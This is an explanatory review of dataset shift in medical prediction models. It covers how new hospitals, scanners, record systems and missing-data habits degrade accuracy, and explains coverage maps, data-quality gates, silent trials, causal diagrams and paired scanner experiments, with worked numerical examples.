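# Dataset shift from new sites, devices and protocols in medical AI: coverage mapping, data-quality gates and silent testing

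## What changes when a medical AI system meets a new hospital

A predictive medical AI model is software that uses a patient's data to make an estimate, such as the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant or that a patient on a ward will catch an infection there. Developers fit the model to past cases from particular hospitals, which have their own scanners, laboratory tests, record systems and patients. A hospital that installs the model later may differ in any of these. The hospital where the developers worked may also come to differ after it replaces a scanner or updates its record software.

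Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. The difference may do no harm. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, uses a narrower definition, in which dataset shift occurs when a system underperforms because of the mismatch. The narrower definition is awkward to apply because a hospital can often see that its data have changed well before it has enough confirmed diagnoses to tell whether the predictions have got worse. The wider definition also covers both the move to another site and change over the years at one site. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how such systems degrade, treats the two as the same statistical problem of comparing one sample of data with another.

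### From the patient to the prediction

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes in unusual detail how data move through a hospital. Each day, its model estimates the risk that each adult inpatient at University of Michigan Health will be infected with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. The researchers fitted the model to 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017.

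Medical devices and laboratory tests turn something about the body into an image or a number, and different devices do this differently. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes a prostate-cancer model developed with a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner and then used in clinics with conventional 1.5-tesla scanners, which produce a different picture of the same prostate. Blood tests also differ. Injured heart muscle releases a protein called troponin, and newer high-sensitivity tests pick up much smaller amounts of it, so a detectable level no longer means what it did, as Finlayson and colleagues point out. Even hospitals that own the same machines can differ in their device mix, the share of cases that comes from each make and model.

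The hospital then stores the measurement under a schema, which is the agreed set of names, types, units, codes and file formats for its data. Diagnoses are stored as codes from the International Classification of Diseases. Both the codes and some of their definitions changed between the ninth and tenth revisions (ICD-9 and ICD-10), so a model built on the older revision may be inaccurate at a hospital that uses the newer one. Field names can change too. In Michigan, the name of a laboratory result sometimes changed when an initial result led to further testing. Software that looks for the old name finds nothing, and in a model whose inputs are all yes-or-no, as Michigan's are, a blank may well become a "no". Such faults existed before AI. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, lists software updates and differences in data fields and codes among the causes of failure in hospitals'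 automatic alerts, and adds that these faults often go undetected.

Preprocessing is every step that turns raw hospital data into the model's input. The Michigan team sorted each numerical variable's values into five bands and recoded everything as 8,070 yes-or-no features. They developed the model on data from a research warehouse, which received most records between a day and a week after staff entered them. That was too slow for a daily risk score, so for live use they built a faster route with a delay of under eight hours. When they ran both routes on the same patients and days, 6,178 of the 8,070 features (77%) differed at least once, but only 1,612 (20%) differed in more than 1% of cases.

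Ötles and colleagues use the term "infrastructure shift" for these differences, which nothing about the patients or the hospital explains. They found two sources. Some differences were inconsistencies, where both routes received the same information about a patient's location but coded it differently. Others arose because a medical record keeps changing after the event. Doctors cancel or alter medication orders, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. A model fitted to warehouse data therefore has the flag during fitting but often lacks it in live use. This is missingness shift, a change in what goes unrecorded, how often, or for which patients. The reason a value is missing also matters. Castro and colleagues repeat the classical distinction between values missing purely by chance, values missing for reasons that other recorded data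 reveal, and values missing because of what they would have been.

Michigan's model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and converts the sum into a score. The weights are the same at every site, which is a problem if they reflect something local. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model for predicting hip fractures that turned out to rely on particular X-ray scanners and technicians. Such weights have little value at a hospital with different machines and staff.

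A threshold then turns the score into a decision. The Michigan team set theirs at the 95th percentile of an earlier year's scores, which flags roughly the top twentieth. If the inputs change and the scores drift upwards, the same threshold flags more people. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) gives the consensus view of an expert group that the UK medicines and devices regulator convened. It cites a case from breast screening in which a software update to the mammography equipment altered the images. Three times as many women would have been called back for further tests, even though the AI model had not changed.

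### Dataset shift as a change in probabilities

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome, say disease or no disease. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs, and dataset shift is any difference in it between development and use. It factorises in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)

A predictive model estimates P(Y given X), the probability of disease for a patient with these inputs. Dataset shifts are usually classified by which probability term changes. Acquisition shift comes from how staff and machines capture the data. To describe it, Castro and colleagues add the symbol Z for the true anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and treat the image X as an imperfect measurement of Z.

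| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | Developers used data from elderly patients; the clinic sees younger ones and diagnoses them in the same way |
| Prevalence shift (also label shift) | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | An outbreak raises the share of patients who have the disease |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | A new guideline gives the same patient a different diagnosis |
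| Acquisition shift | P(X given Z) | The patients and their disease | The hospital buys a different scanner |

It is tempting to file a new scanner under covariate shift, because the visible change is in X. But covariate shift in the strict sense is a fairly comfortable situation: P(Y given X) stays put, so what the model learned remains true, at least for inputs of a kind that occurred in development. A new device gives no such assurance. Suppose that the disease shows in the anatomy and that the image tells nothing about the disease beyond what it tells about the anatomy. Then

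P(Y given X) = the sum, over every possible anatomy z, of P(Y given Z = z) × P(Z = z given X)

The new device changes which images a given anatomy produces. It therefore generally changes which anatomy a given image points to, which is the last term, and with it the probability of disease for that image. Troponin is the same argument in one number: a barely detectable level now points to a different group of patients. (The argument does not carry over to outcomes that a person reads off the image, such as the outline of a tumour, since there the label follows the picture.)

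Papers define covariate shift differently. Guan and colleagues use the strict definition. Rotalinti and colleagues define "covariate drift" as any change in P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) also changes, and they include the mammography update. Their usage is legitimate, but a reader who assumes the strict definition will be too optimistic about new machines.

Prevalence shift also changes P(Y given X), but more predictably. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease for a patient with given inputs are the odds in the whole population multiplied by a factor that depends only on P(X given Y). If the disease becomes more common, every patient's odds rise by the same factor. The model can still rank patients as well as before, but the probabilities it gives are too low.

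A new site usually brings more than one kind of shift. In the prostate example, the development data also came mostly from younger men, so both the scanner and the patients change when the model moves to ordinary clinics. Castro and colleagues warn that a model fitted to such data could use image quality to predict cancer risk.

### Measures of accuracy

Most evidence on dataset shift is reported as a change in one of a few measures. An invented example with 1,000 patients is enough to define the basic ones. In this example, the model flags each patient whose score reaches a threshold.

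| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the model flags, which in the table is 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, 810 of 900, or 90%. The operating point is the threshold together with the sensitivity and specificity it gives. A lower threshold catches more disease but also flags more healthy people. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, here 80 of 170, or 47%, and it falls quickly as the disease becomes rarer.

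AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the disease.

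A model can have a high AUROC and still be useless at its operating point. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On data from 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91. Clinicians often use a threshold of 10% to choose more extensive surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each woman who needs one. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but no score could exceed 1%, so no woman would reach the threshold and sensitivity would be zero.

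At a new hospital, a model can still rank patients well while its risk estimates are too high or too low. Guan and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, which tends to underestimate risk at a hospital where 20% have it. They also cite a study that followed seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years and found that their calibration worsened even though their ranking of patients held up.

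The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about why a model's performance dropped. Ötles and colleagues compared their model on warehouse data from 2019–20, warehouse data from 2020–21, and live data from 2020–21, which separates the effect of the passing year from the effect of the data route. AUROC rose from 0.778 to 0.783 with the year and fell to 0.767 with the change of route, so the route accounts for the whole loss. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome (lower is better), worsened from 0.163 to 0.186 with the year and only to 0.189 with the route, so the year accounts for most of that loss. In their abstract, Ötles and colleagues attribute the gap primarily to infrastructure, which fits the AUROC results but not the Brier scores. The AUROC differences are small enough to be chance, and they come from one model at one hospital.

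### The checklist of 2021 and its three safeguards

The letter by Finlayson and colleagues was an early attempt to set out in one place what a hospital might do about dataset shift. The group came from medicine, computer science and law, and included the chair of the committee that had switched off a sepsis alert in Michigan the year before. They sort the causes of shift into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour. For each, they describe what a hospital's AI committee and its frontline clinicians should look for and how they might respond.

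Three items in the table apply before a model goes live or a system changes. The committee should compare the types of input device the model's developers assumed with those the hospital has. Before a new record system replaces an old one, the committee should check the variable mappings, which specify which field in the new system supplies each model input. When a model moves into a new clinical context, the committee should consider running it silently for a time, with its output hidden from clinicians.

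If a model behaves differently after a major software update, the letter recommends investigating the cause before deciding whether to correct the mappings, retrain the model, or do both. That order seems right to me, since retraining on wrongly mapped data would build the error into the model.

The order also matters for choosing a remedy, because a fault in the data pipeline should be repaired there, and the model needs refitting only if the fault is in what it has learned.

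The checklist is expert advice with examples. The letter gives no data on whether hospitals that follow the checklist have fewer failures. It recommends silent running for new clinical settings, such as a move from inpatients to outpatients, but for a new record system it recommends only careful mapping beforehand and statistical monitoring afterwards. Testing changed preprocessing silently, before anyone acts on the output, goes beyond the letter's advice.

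A coverage map is a table that lists the sites, devices, protocols and data patterns a model meets in use, alongside the evidence that it works on each. The term has no settled use in the medical literature. A row with no evidence means that nobody has tested the model under that condition, so whether it fails there is unknown. When real cases from a device are scarce, a robustness test can supply part of the evidence by changing the input in a controlled way and measuring how much the output or accuracy changes.

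A data-quality gate is an automatic check that passes, flags or holds an input before anyone uses the model's output. It checks cases individually because, as Guan and colleagues explain, a single extreme laboratory value or unreadable image can produce a confident but wrong prediction even when the data as a whole have not shifted. A shift detector complements the gate by using a statistical test to compare recent inputs or outputs with a reference set.

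A silent trial runs a system on live patients without showing its output to clinicians. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, note that it is also called a "shadow trial" or "silent evaluation", and that its uses include choosing thresholds and testing workflow. The Michigan infection study was a silent trial whose scores went to a secure server that no clinical staff could see. It found that the live route failed to run on 10 of 356 days, a problem that warehouse data could not have shown. Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, found 75 such studies and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Far fewer of the studies reported checking outputs against the clinical truth on site than reported technical measures such as AUROC.

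When a trial finds a problem in the model, some remedies change more of it than others. Recalibration adjusts only the scores or the threshold, while retraining fits the model's parameters again on new or additional data.

### Why different kinds of evidence can disagree

The following sections are organized by kind of evidence, because a result depends heavily on how the researchers obtained it. A mathematical argument establishes what happens if its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold. An experiment that changes one scanner setting can show that the setting caused an effect, but the change may be larger or smaller than any a real hospital would make. Comparisons between hospitals involve realistic changes, but these occur together, so it is hard to tell whether the scanner or the patients caused the difference.

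Coverage audits count what developers have tested, but a model may work perfectly well on an untested machine. Tests of shift detectors measure whether a change gets noticed, not whether it matters to patients. A silent trial uses live data but leaves out what clinicians would do with the output. In clinical use, their response can change the data. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of sepsis, where early treatment prompted by the model can simultaneously alter the patient's physiology, the tests that doctors order and the link between the inputs and the recorded outcome.

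## Theory: how a changed input breaks a fixed model

A model with fixed weights and a fixed threshold always gives the same output for the same input. Its error rates can still change, because they also depend on how the inputs relate to the patients' actual conditions. The calculations in this section use invented numbers and very simple models so readers can check every step by hand.

### A new scanner and an old threshold

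Suppose a model gives each scan a score. Healthy patients' scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and diseased patients' scores follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The hospital flags every score above 1.

The hospital then buys a scanner whose images add 0.8 to every score. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, t for the threshold and s for the amount the scanner adds. Then

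sensitivity = Φ(2 + s − t) and specificity = Φ(t − s)

On the old scanner, s is 0, and sensitivity and specificity are both Φ(1), or 84%. On the new scanner, s is 0.8, so sensitivity rises to Φ(1.8), or 96%, and specificity falls to Φ(0.2), or 58%. AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or 92%, on both scanners, because it depends only on the difference between a diseased patient's score and a healthy patient's. The new scanner raises both scores by 0.8, so that difference still has mean 2 and standard deviation √2.

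| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84% | 96% |
| Specificity | 84% | 58% |
| AUROC | 92% | 92% |
| Patients flagged, out of 1,000 of whom 100 are diseased | 227 | 475 |
| Healthy patients among those flagged | 143 | 379 |

A hospital would miss this failure if it tracked only AUROC, which would look normal, or only sensitivity, which would improve. The breast-screening software update that would have tripled recalls seems to be a failure of this general kind.

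Raising the threshold to 1.8 restores the old error rates exactly, but the hospital first has to know that the scanner caused the rise. With 10% of patients diseased, the average score goes from 0.2 to 1.0. The average would also reach 1.0 on the old scanner if half the patients had the disease. In that case the old threshold would still give 84% and 84%, and raising it to 1.8 would cut sensitivity to 58%. (The spread of the scores differs between the two cases, but only someone who already knew the shape of both distributions could make use of that.)

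A constant shift does less harm than added noise, because moving the threshold can correct it. If the new machine instead left the average scores unchanged but made the scores noisier, with a standard deviation of 1.5, AUROC would fall to 83%, and the threshold of 1 would give 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity. No other threshold would restore the original sensitivity and specificity, because the noisier scores contain less information about the disease.

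Most hospitals replace machines one at a time, so the device mix matters too. If half of the healthy and half of the diseased patients go through the new scanner, sensitivity is 90%, specificity 71% and AUROC 90.5%, although AUROC on each scanner alone is still 92.1%. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* calls this mixture component shift, in which the share of data from each source changes and nobody knows which source a given item came from. Even with the same model and the same two machines, the pooled AUROC also depends on which patients go to which machine. It would be 97.6% if every diseased patient went to the new scanner and every healthy one to the old, and 80.2% if the allocation were reversed.

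### Missing findings stored as "absent"

Hospital records mostly list what staff found. A patient with no code for a disease may have tested negative or may never have been checked for it. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* calls this "hidden missingness".

Take a finding that half of all patients have. The risk of disease is 40% with it and 10% without it. Staff fail to record it in a fraction m of the patients who have it, and the software stores every gap as "absent". (A gap does no harm for a patient who lacks the finding, since "absent" is then correct.) Out of 1,000 patients, the "absent" group contains the 500 who really lack the finding, 50 of them diseased, and another 500m who have it, 200m of them diseased. So

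risk among those recorded "absent" = (50 + 200m) / (500 + 500m) = (0.1 + 0.4m) / (1 + m)

This is 12.7% at a hospital where m is 0.1 and 21.3% at one where m is 0.6, even though the patients at the two hospitals are equally ill.

A model fitted at the first hospital predicts a 12.7% risk for every patient recorded "absent" at both hospitals. If clinicians act at a predicted risk of 15% or more, they act only on patients recorded "present". That group includes 180 of the 250 diseased patients (72%) at the first hospital, but 80 of 250 (32%) at the second.

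*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) reports a gap of this size among 121,329 adults whom a regional US healthcare provider had tested for COVID-19. The provider's records showed 40.5% of them as vaccinated, while public-health data put the true share of adults in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many had presumably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium, so the provider had no record of it. Adding a question about vaccination to the intake form would quickly raise the recorded share, even if the true share stayed the same.

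Zhou and colleagues define missingness shift as a change only in the process that creates the gaps, with the joint distribution of patients and outcomes the same at both sites. They concentrate on the case in which each input goes missing at random, at a fixed rate for each site, and is recorded as zero. In the example, P(Y given X) changes because the risk for a patient recorded "absent" rises from 12.7% to 21.3%. P(X given Y) also changes, because the share of diseased patients recorded "present" falls from 72% to 32%. Covariate shift holds the first term fixed and prevalence shift holds the second fixed, so the standard corrections for those shifts are not valid here.

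The error that a missing input can cause in a linear model has no upper limit. In one published example, two inputs nearly cancel. Let the outcome be 3X₁ + X₂ plus noise, where X₂ is itself −3X₁ plus noise, and X₁ and each source of noise have variance 1. The outcome then has a variance of 2. At a site that never records X₁, the fixed model has only the X₂ term, with nothing to offset it. Its mean squared error is 10, compared with 2 from predicting the average outcome for everyone.

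It is generally impossible to tell from the records alone how many findings are missing. A finding will be recorded for 25% of patients if half have it and staff record it half the time, or if a quarter have it and staff always record it. But Zhou and colleagues prove that the ratio between two sites' recorded shares is enough to adapt a model from one to the other. In the example, the recorded share is 45% at the first hospital and 20% at the second. Randomly deleting 55.6% (1 − 20/45) of the first hospital's "present" entries leaves 200 patients "present" and 800 "absent". Of those 800, 170 have the disease, the same 21.3% as at the second hospital. A model fitted to the altered data suits the second hospital, and fitting it requires no diagnoses from there.

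The proof assumes that the two hospitals are identical apart from random gaps in their data, which is a strong assumption. On real intensive-care data from two hospitals, with 3,006 and 2,663 patients, the corrections made predictions of death worse. A linear model moved from one hospital to the other had an AUROC of 0.593 without correction and 0.540 or 0.555 with correction, depending on the version used. In the opposite direction, the AUROC was 0.576 without correction and 0.556 or 0.511 with it. Zhou and colleagues point out that the hospitals probably differ in their patients too, and that doctors choose tests according to a patient's state. They suggest that the natural use for the corrections is after a sudden change in clerical practice at a single site, but they had no such data to test them on.

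### When a missingness indicator helps

A missingness indicator is an extra input that marks whether a value is missing. Adding one to the example splits patients into three groups instead of two. If staff skip the finding at random, equally often in patients with and without it, the risk is 40% for "present", 10% for "absent" and 25% for "not recorded". How often staff skip it changes the size of the groups but not their risks, so a model that has learned these risks predicts the correct risk for each group at both hospitals.

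Zhou and colleagues prove more generally that the shift is ordinary covariate shift if the gaps are random or depend only on other inputs that are always recorded. The probability of a gap is then the same factor in the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule, so it cancels.

Whether the condition holds depends on how a hospital works. *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* gives examples. A laboratory backlog creates random gaps, which meet the condition. If sicker patients have more tests, the condition still holds as long as the record shows how sick they are, and fails otherwise.

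When it fails, the indicator reflects local recording habits. Suppose that hospital A leaves the finding unrecorded for 60% of patients who have it and 20% of those who do not, and that these rates are reversed at hospital B. The risk among patients with a missing value is (0.4a + 0.1b)/(a + b), where a and b are the missing rates for patients with and without the finding. That gives 32.5% at A and 17.5% at B. The overall share of missing values is 40% at both hospitals, so counting them would not reveal the difference.

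The meaning of a doctor's test order often depends on policy. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a sepsis model that learns to associate an order for a lactate test with a high risk of sepsis. If a new policy requires the test more often, an order no longer means that a doctor was worried. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), on predicting bloodstream infections from central lines, gives the example of nurses who must tick a box for routine checks as part of their job evaluation. This requirement can make a missing entry uninformative when it was once informative.

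Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, argue that developers must choose between two probabilities, the risk given the recorded values alone and the risk given both those values and the pattern of gaps. The risk based on both uses more information, so it is at least as accurate wherever the pattern means what it did in the development data. Developers can also estimate it from their own data, whatever causes the gaps. The risk given the recorded values alone is unaffected by missingness shift, but it is harder to estimate and verify because doing so generally requires assumptions about values nobody recorded.

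Their data from 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux show how strong such a signal can be. Of the 121 patients with no record of whether their blood oxygen was low, 48 (40%) had severe injuries, compared with 9 of the 50 (18%) with recorded low oxygen. In the paper's own example, however, staff may skip the measurement when a patient looks stable, which would make a missing value reassuring. Both patterns are plausible, and a model that had learned one would be wrong at a hospital with the other.

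The same data are weaker evidence that using the pattern of missing values improves predictions. Fitting a separate model for each pattern gave a Brier score of 0.165, compared with 0.228 for filling in the missing values and ignoring the pattern, and 0.299 for filling them in and adding indicators of which were missing. But predicting the average risk of 21.7% for every patient would score 0.170, so the separate models were barely better than this constant prediction and the other two methods were worse. The paper includes no test under missingness shift.

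Using a model can change which data are missing. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) illustrates this with synthetic data. Once staff know that a variable is predictive, they may record it differently, but the model's accuracy depended on how they recorded it before.

How to record a missing value and whether to use it as a predictor seem best treated as separate decisions. A hospital should always store "not recorded" differently from "absent", because otherwise nobody can detect or repair the problem. Whether the model should use the gap as a predictor depends on its cause; doing so is fairly safe if the cause is a laboratory backlog, but not if it is a doctor's suspicion. Either way, developers should test the model with the gaps that will occur in use. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) found in a large simulation and one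 real example that many common combinations of methods, with gaps handled one way in development and another in use, lead to biased or poorer performance.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

In the earlier example of a finding stored only as "present" or "absent", the share recorded "present" could drop from 45% to 20% before the hospital has any new diagnoses to check. This could happen in at least two ways.

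In the first case, a specialist clinic opens nearby and takes many of the patients whose records show the finding, selecting them only by that entry. The remaining patients are of the same kinds as before, but in different proportions. In the second case, no patients leave, but a new record system makes the finding harder to enter, so m rises from 0.1 to 0.6.

| Per 1,000 patients | Before | Clinic opens | Recording gets worse |
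|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded "present" | 450 | 200 | 200 |
| Actual risk in that group | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Recorded "absent" | 550 | 800 | 800 |
| Actual risk in that group | 12.7% | 12.7% | 21.3% |
| Risk the model gives that group | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% |

The model is right for everyone after the clinic opens. After the recording change, it predicts 102 diseased patients in the "absent" group, but the actual number is 170.

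Any change in P(X) can occur in two worlds, a harmless one where P(Y given X) stays the same and a harmful one where it changes. A test that uses only the inputs receives samples from the same distribution in both worlds, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm in either. If it detects the harmful change 95% of the time, it also raises an alarm 95% of the time after the harmless one. Monitoring the model's scores does not help, because the model computes them from the inputs. A larger sample or a better algorithm does not help either. Concept shift is the extreme case, where P(X) does not change at all and a test on the inputs therefore cannot detect the shift.

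Distinguishing the two worlds takes information from outside the inputs, such as a referral log, a missingness indicator or diagnoses. Among 400 patients recorded "absent", diagnoses would show disease in about 51 in the first world and about 85 in the second. An assumption can also replace data. The correction for random gaps relies on one, but that correction would be wrong after the clinic opened.

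In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) want hospitals to run two separate tests, one for a change in the data and one for a fall in performance larger than a set tolerance. The second needs diagnoses, which they note are often late, expensive or unavailable. They also warn that tests for covariate shift assume an unchanged P(Y given X), which usually cannot be verified without an explicit test. Yet they count changes in how data are collected as covariate shift, even though that assumption often fails for such changes. Practical detectors are useful, but they can only show that something has changed.

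### What a causal diagram adds

When the data cannot show whether a change is harmful, knowing how the data were produced may help. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) begins with a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the inputs have a different distribution. Investigators try importance weighting, which gives more weight to development cases that resemble the new site's patients. This does little good because weighting relies on P(Y given X) staying the same, and the two hospitals use different monitors that give different readings for the same patient. The right remedy was to calibrate the measurements.

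Their method is to draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A square marks whatever differs between sites, and an arrow runs from it to each variable whose mechanism it alters. For a scan, the disease affects the anatomy, the anatomy affects the image, and the scanner also affects the image. With Z for the anatomy, as before, the joint distribution is

P(Y, Z, X) = P(Y) × P(Z given Y) × P(X given Z)

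A new scanner changes only the last factor, how the machine turns the body into an image. This diagram therefore treats that mechanism as unstable and the way the disease changes the body as stable. A diagnostic model predicts disease from the image, against the causal direction, so it depends on all three factors. Butler and colleagues call the scanner's effect an anti-causal features shift.

Causal direction matters because, when the inputs are the direct causes of the outcome, a change in how common those causes are leaves P(Y given X) unchanged, provided that no hidden common cause has changed too. Castro and colleagues based their 2020 account of medical imaging on the same distinction. Butler and colleagues credit Adarsh Subbaswamy and Suchi Saria with pointing out a further advantage, that developers can work out the effect of a shift before it happens and design the model accordingly.

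One example of such a design starts with a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years, based on a blood or spinal-fluid marker and whether the patient takes the drug donepezil. Some clinics prescribe donepezil at the first signs of dementia, others only when symptoms are advanced. A model trained at a clinic that prescribes late associates the prescription with approaching severe dementia, so it gives false alarms at clinics that prescribe early. The diagram has an arrow from clinic policy to the prescription but none to the marker, so the developers drop the prescription and keep the marker. This lowers accuracy somewhat at the original clinic, so keeping the prescription may be better if the policies differ only a little.

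Patient selection can also make an input unstable. In another case from Butler and colleagues, asthma and heart failure are unrelated in the population, but either can lead to hospital admission. Admitted patients without asthma tend to have worse heart failure, because it is more likely to be the reason they were admitted. A model fitted to inpatients may therefore learn that asthma protects against readmission for heart failure, and the strength of this false link depends on how strict the hospital is about admissions. Butler and colleagues reason through these cases but do not report measurements showing that the resulting models perform better.

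The conclusions depend most on the arrows that are absent, because omitting an arrow assumes that a mechanism does not differ between sites. A necessary arrow is easy to miss. In an introductory example, Butler and colleagues consider a wider lung cancer screening programme, which finds patients before they have lost much weight. They draw one arrow, from the screening policy to weight loss. But the model is meant to predict lung cancer diagnoses, and wider screening presumably also changes who is diagnosed, which would require a second arrow. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that real diagrams are often wrong or incomplete, and that some influences, such as professional norms, may not fit into a diagram.

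*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 82 studies, identifies ignorability as an assumption behind much of this work. Ignorability means that the scanner or protocol has no further connection with the outcome once the analysis accounts for the observed data. The assumption fails if doctors send sicker patients to the newer machine for reasons that nobody records. The survey also finds it unclear when researchers can reliably identify stable mechanisms if imaging protocols, labelling practices and the mix of diseases all change together, as they tend to when a model moves between hospitals. An experiment can make some of these assumptions easier to defend. If the same patients go through both scanners within a short time, their anatomy and disease are practically the same in both sets of images, so the difference in the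 model's scores comes from the machines.

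## Controlled experiments on scanners, stains and imaging protocols

### One specimen through two machines

A pathology slide holds a thin slice of tissue on glass. Laboratories usually stain the tissue with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colours the cell nuclei purple and most of the rest pink. Two scanners can photograph the same slide at high magnification. Because the patient, tissue, stain and diagnosis are the same in both images, any differences come from the scanners or from the noise between repeat scans.

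Pairing also lets a small study detect a small effect. Suppose that scores vary between patients with a standard deviation of 1 and that a slide's scores on the two scanners have a correlation of 0.9. With 50 slides per scanner, the standard error of the average difference is √(2/50), or 0.20, if the scanners scan different patients' slides, and √(2 × 0.1/50), or 0.063, if they scan the same slides. An unpaired study would need 500 slides per scanner to reach the same standard error as the paired one.

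Stains are harder than scanners to compare on identical tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses PLISM, a public dataset covering 46 human tissue types and 91 combinations of 13 H&E protocols and seven scanners. All seven scanners imaged the same tissue section, but each stain went onto a different, neighbouring section. Neighbouring sections have the same architecture but not exactly the same cells, so a measured stain effect includes a small difference in the tissue itself.

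Researchers can scan one group of volunteers on several MRI machines. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, cite work by Navarro-González and colleagues, who scanned the same 20 people on eight scanners. Mammograms expose patients to radiation, which limits how often a patient can have one. In their study protocol, *A systematic approach to study the effects of acquisition parameters*, Hernández, Pakarinen and colleagues (2025) therefore plan to image surgically removed breast tissue from up to 200 patients, using two mammography machines and many settings. Removed tissue does not fully replicate a breast in a living patient, and the protocol sets the compression case by case because nobody had published a guide to imaging such tissue.

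Without pairing, researchers can match the groups on an important variable. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, tested methods that learn what healthy brains look like and mark deviations. They sorted stroke scans into four bands by the amount of damaged tissue and compared familiar with unfamiliar scanners within each band. When the damage was extensive, most of the methods that reconstruct a healthy version of the scan did significantly worse on unfamiliar scanners. Matching rules out lesion size as the explanation, but age or other patient differences could still contribute. Such differences could also contribute to another of their results, in which one fixed threshold gave very different false positive rates in three groups of healthy people.

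The weakest design compares whole hospitals. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) tested a model that predicts how a laboratory preserved its tissue. Accuracy was 89% at the home site, which used a Leica scanner, and 81% on a public collection scanned on a different Leica model. It fell to 56% at a hospital with a Philips scanner and 50% at one with a 3DHISTECH scanner. This pattern fits a scanner effect, but those two hospitals also had different laboratories and patients. AUROC was 0.72 at both, so an unsuitable threshold probably explains some of the lost accuracy.

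| Design | The same in both groups | What can still differ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same slide on several scanners | Patient, tissue, stain, diagnosis | Repeat-scan noise | Scanner comparisons in PLISM |
| Neighbouring sections with different stains | Patient, tissue architecture | The exact cells | Stain comparisons in PLISM |
| Same people on several MRI scanners | Patient | Small changes between visits, position | Navarro-González and colleagues |
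| Different patients, matched | The matched feature | Everything unmatched | Frotscher and colleagues |
| Different hospitals | At most the task and the model | Patients, laboratory, scanner, labelling | *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* |

### Early results with slides and scans

*Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested how well models find dividing cells, using 200 breast tumours and four scanners. Models trained on images from the same scanner they were tested on had an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 0.683, compared with 0.325 for models trained on images from a single other scanner. A metric of the distance between the scanners' images did not reflect these losses, which is consistent with the earlier argument that a change in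 the inputs does not reveal how much harm it does.

*Mind the Gap* (2022) found that neither training on several scanners nor pretraining the network to give matching outputs for different scanners fully removed the differences between scanners in how well models outlined tumours. All the models did worst on the same scanner, even though every experiment had included it in training. Including a scanner in the development data is therefore weak evidence that a model works well on it.

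How much performance a model loses on an unfamiliar scanner depends on the type of image. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found a loss in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanner. On average, losses were largest for MRI, moderate for X-ray and minimal for CT. The proposed explanation is that image features depend more on acquisition settings in some types of image than in others.

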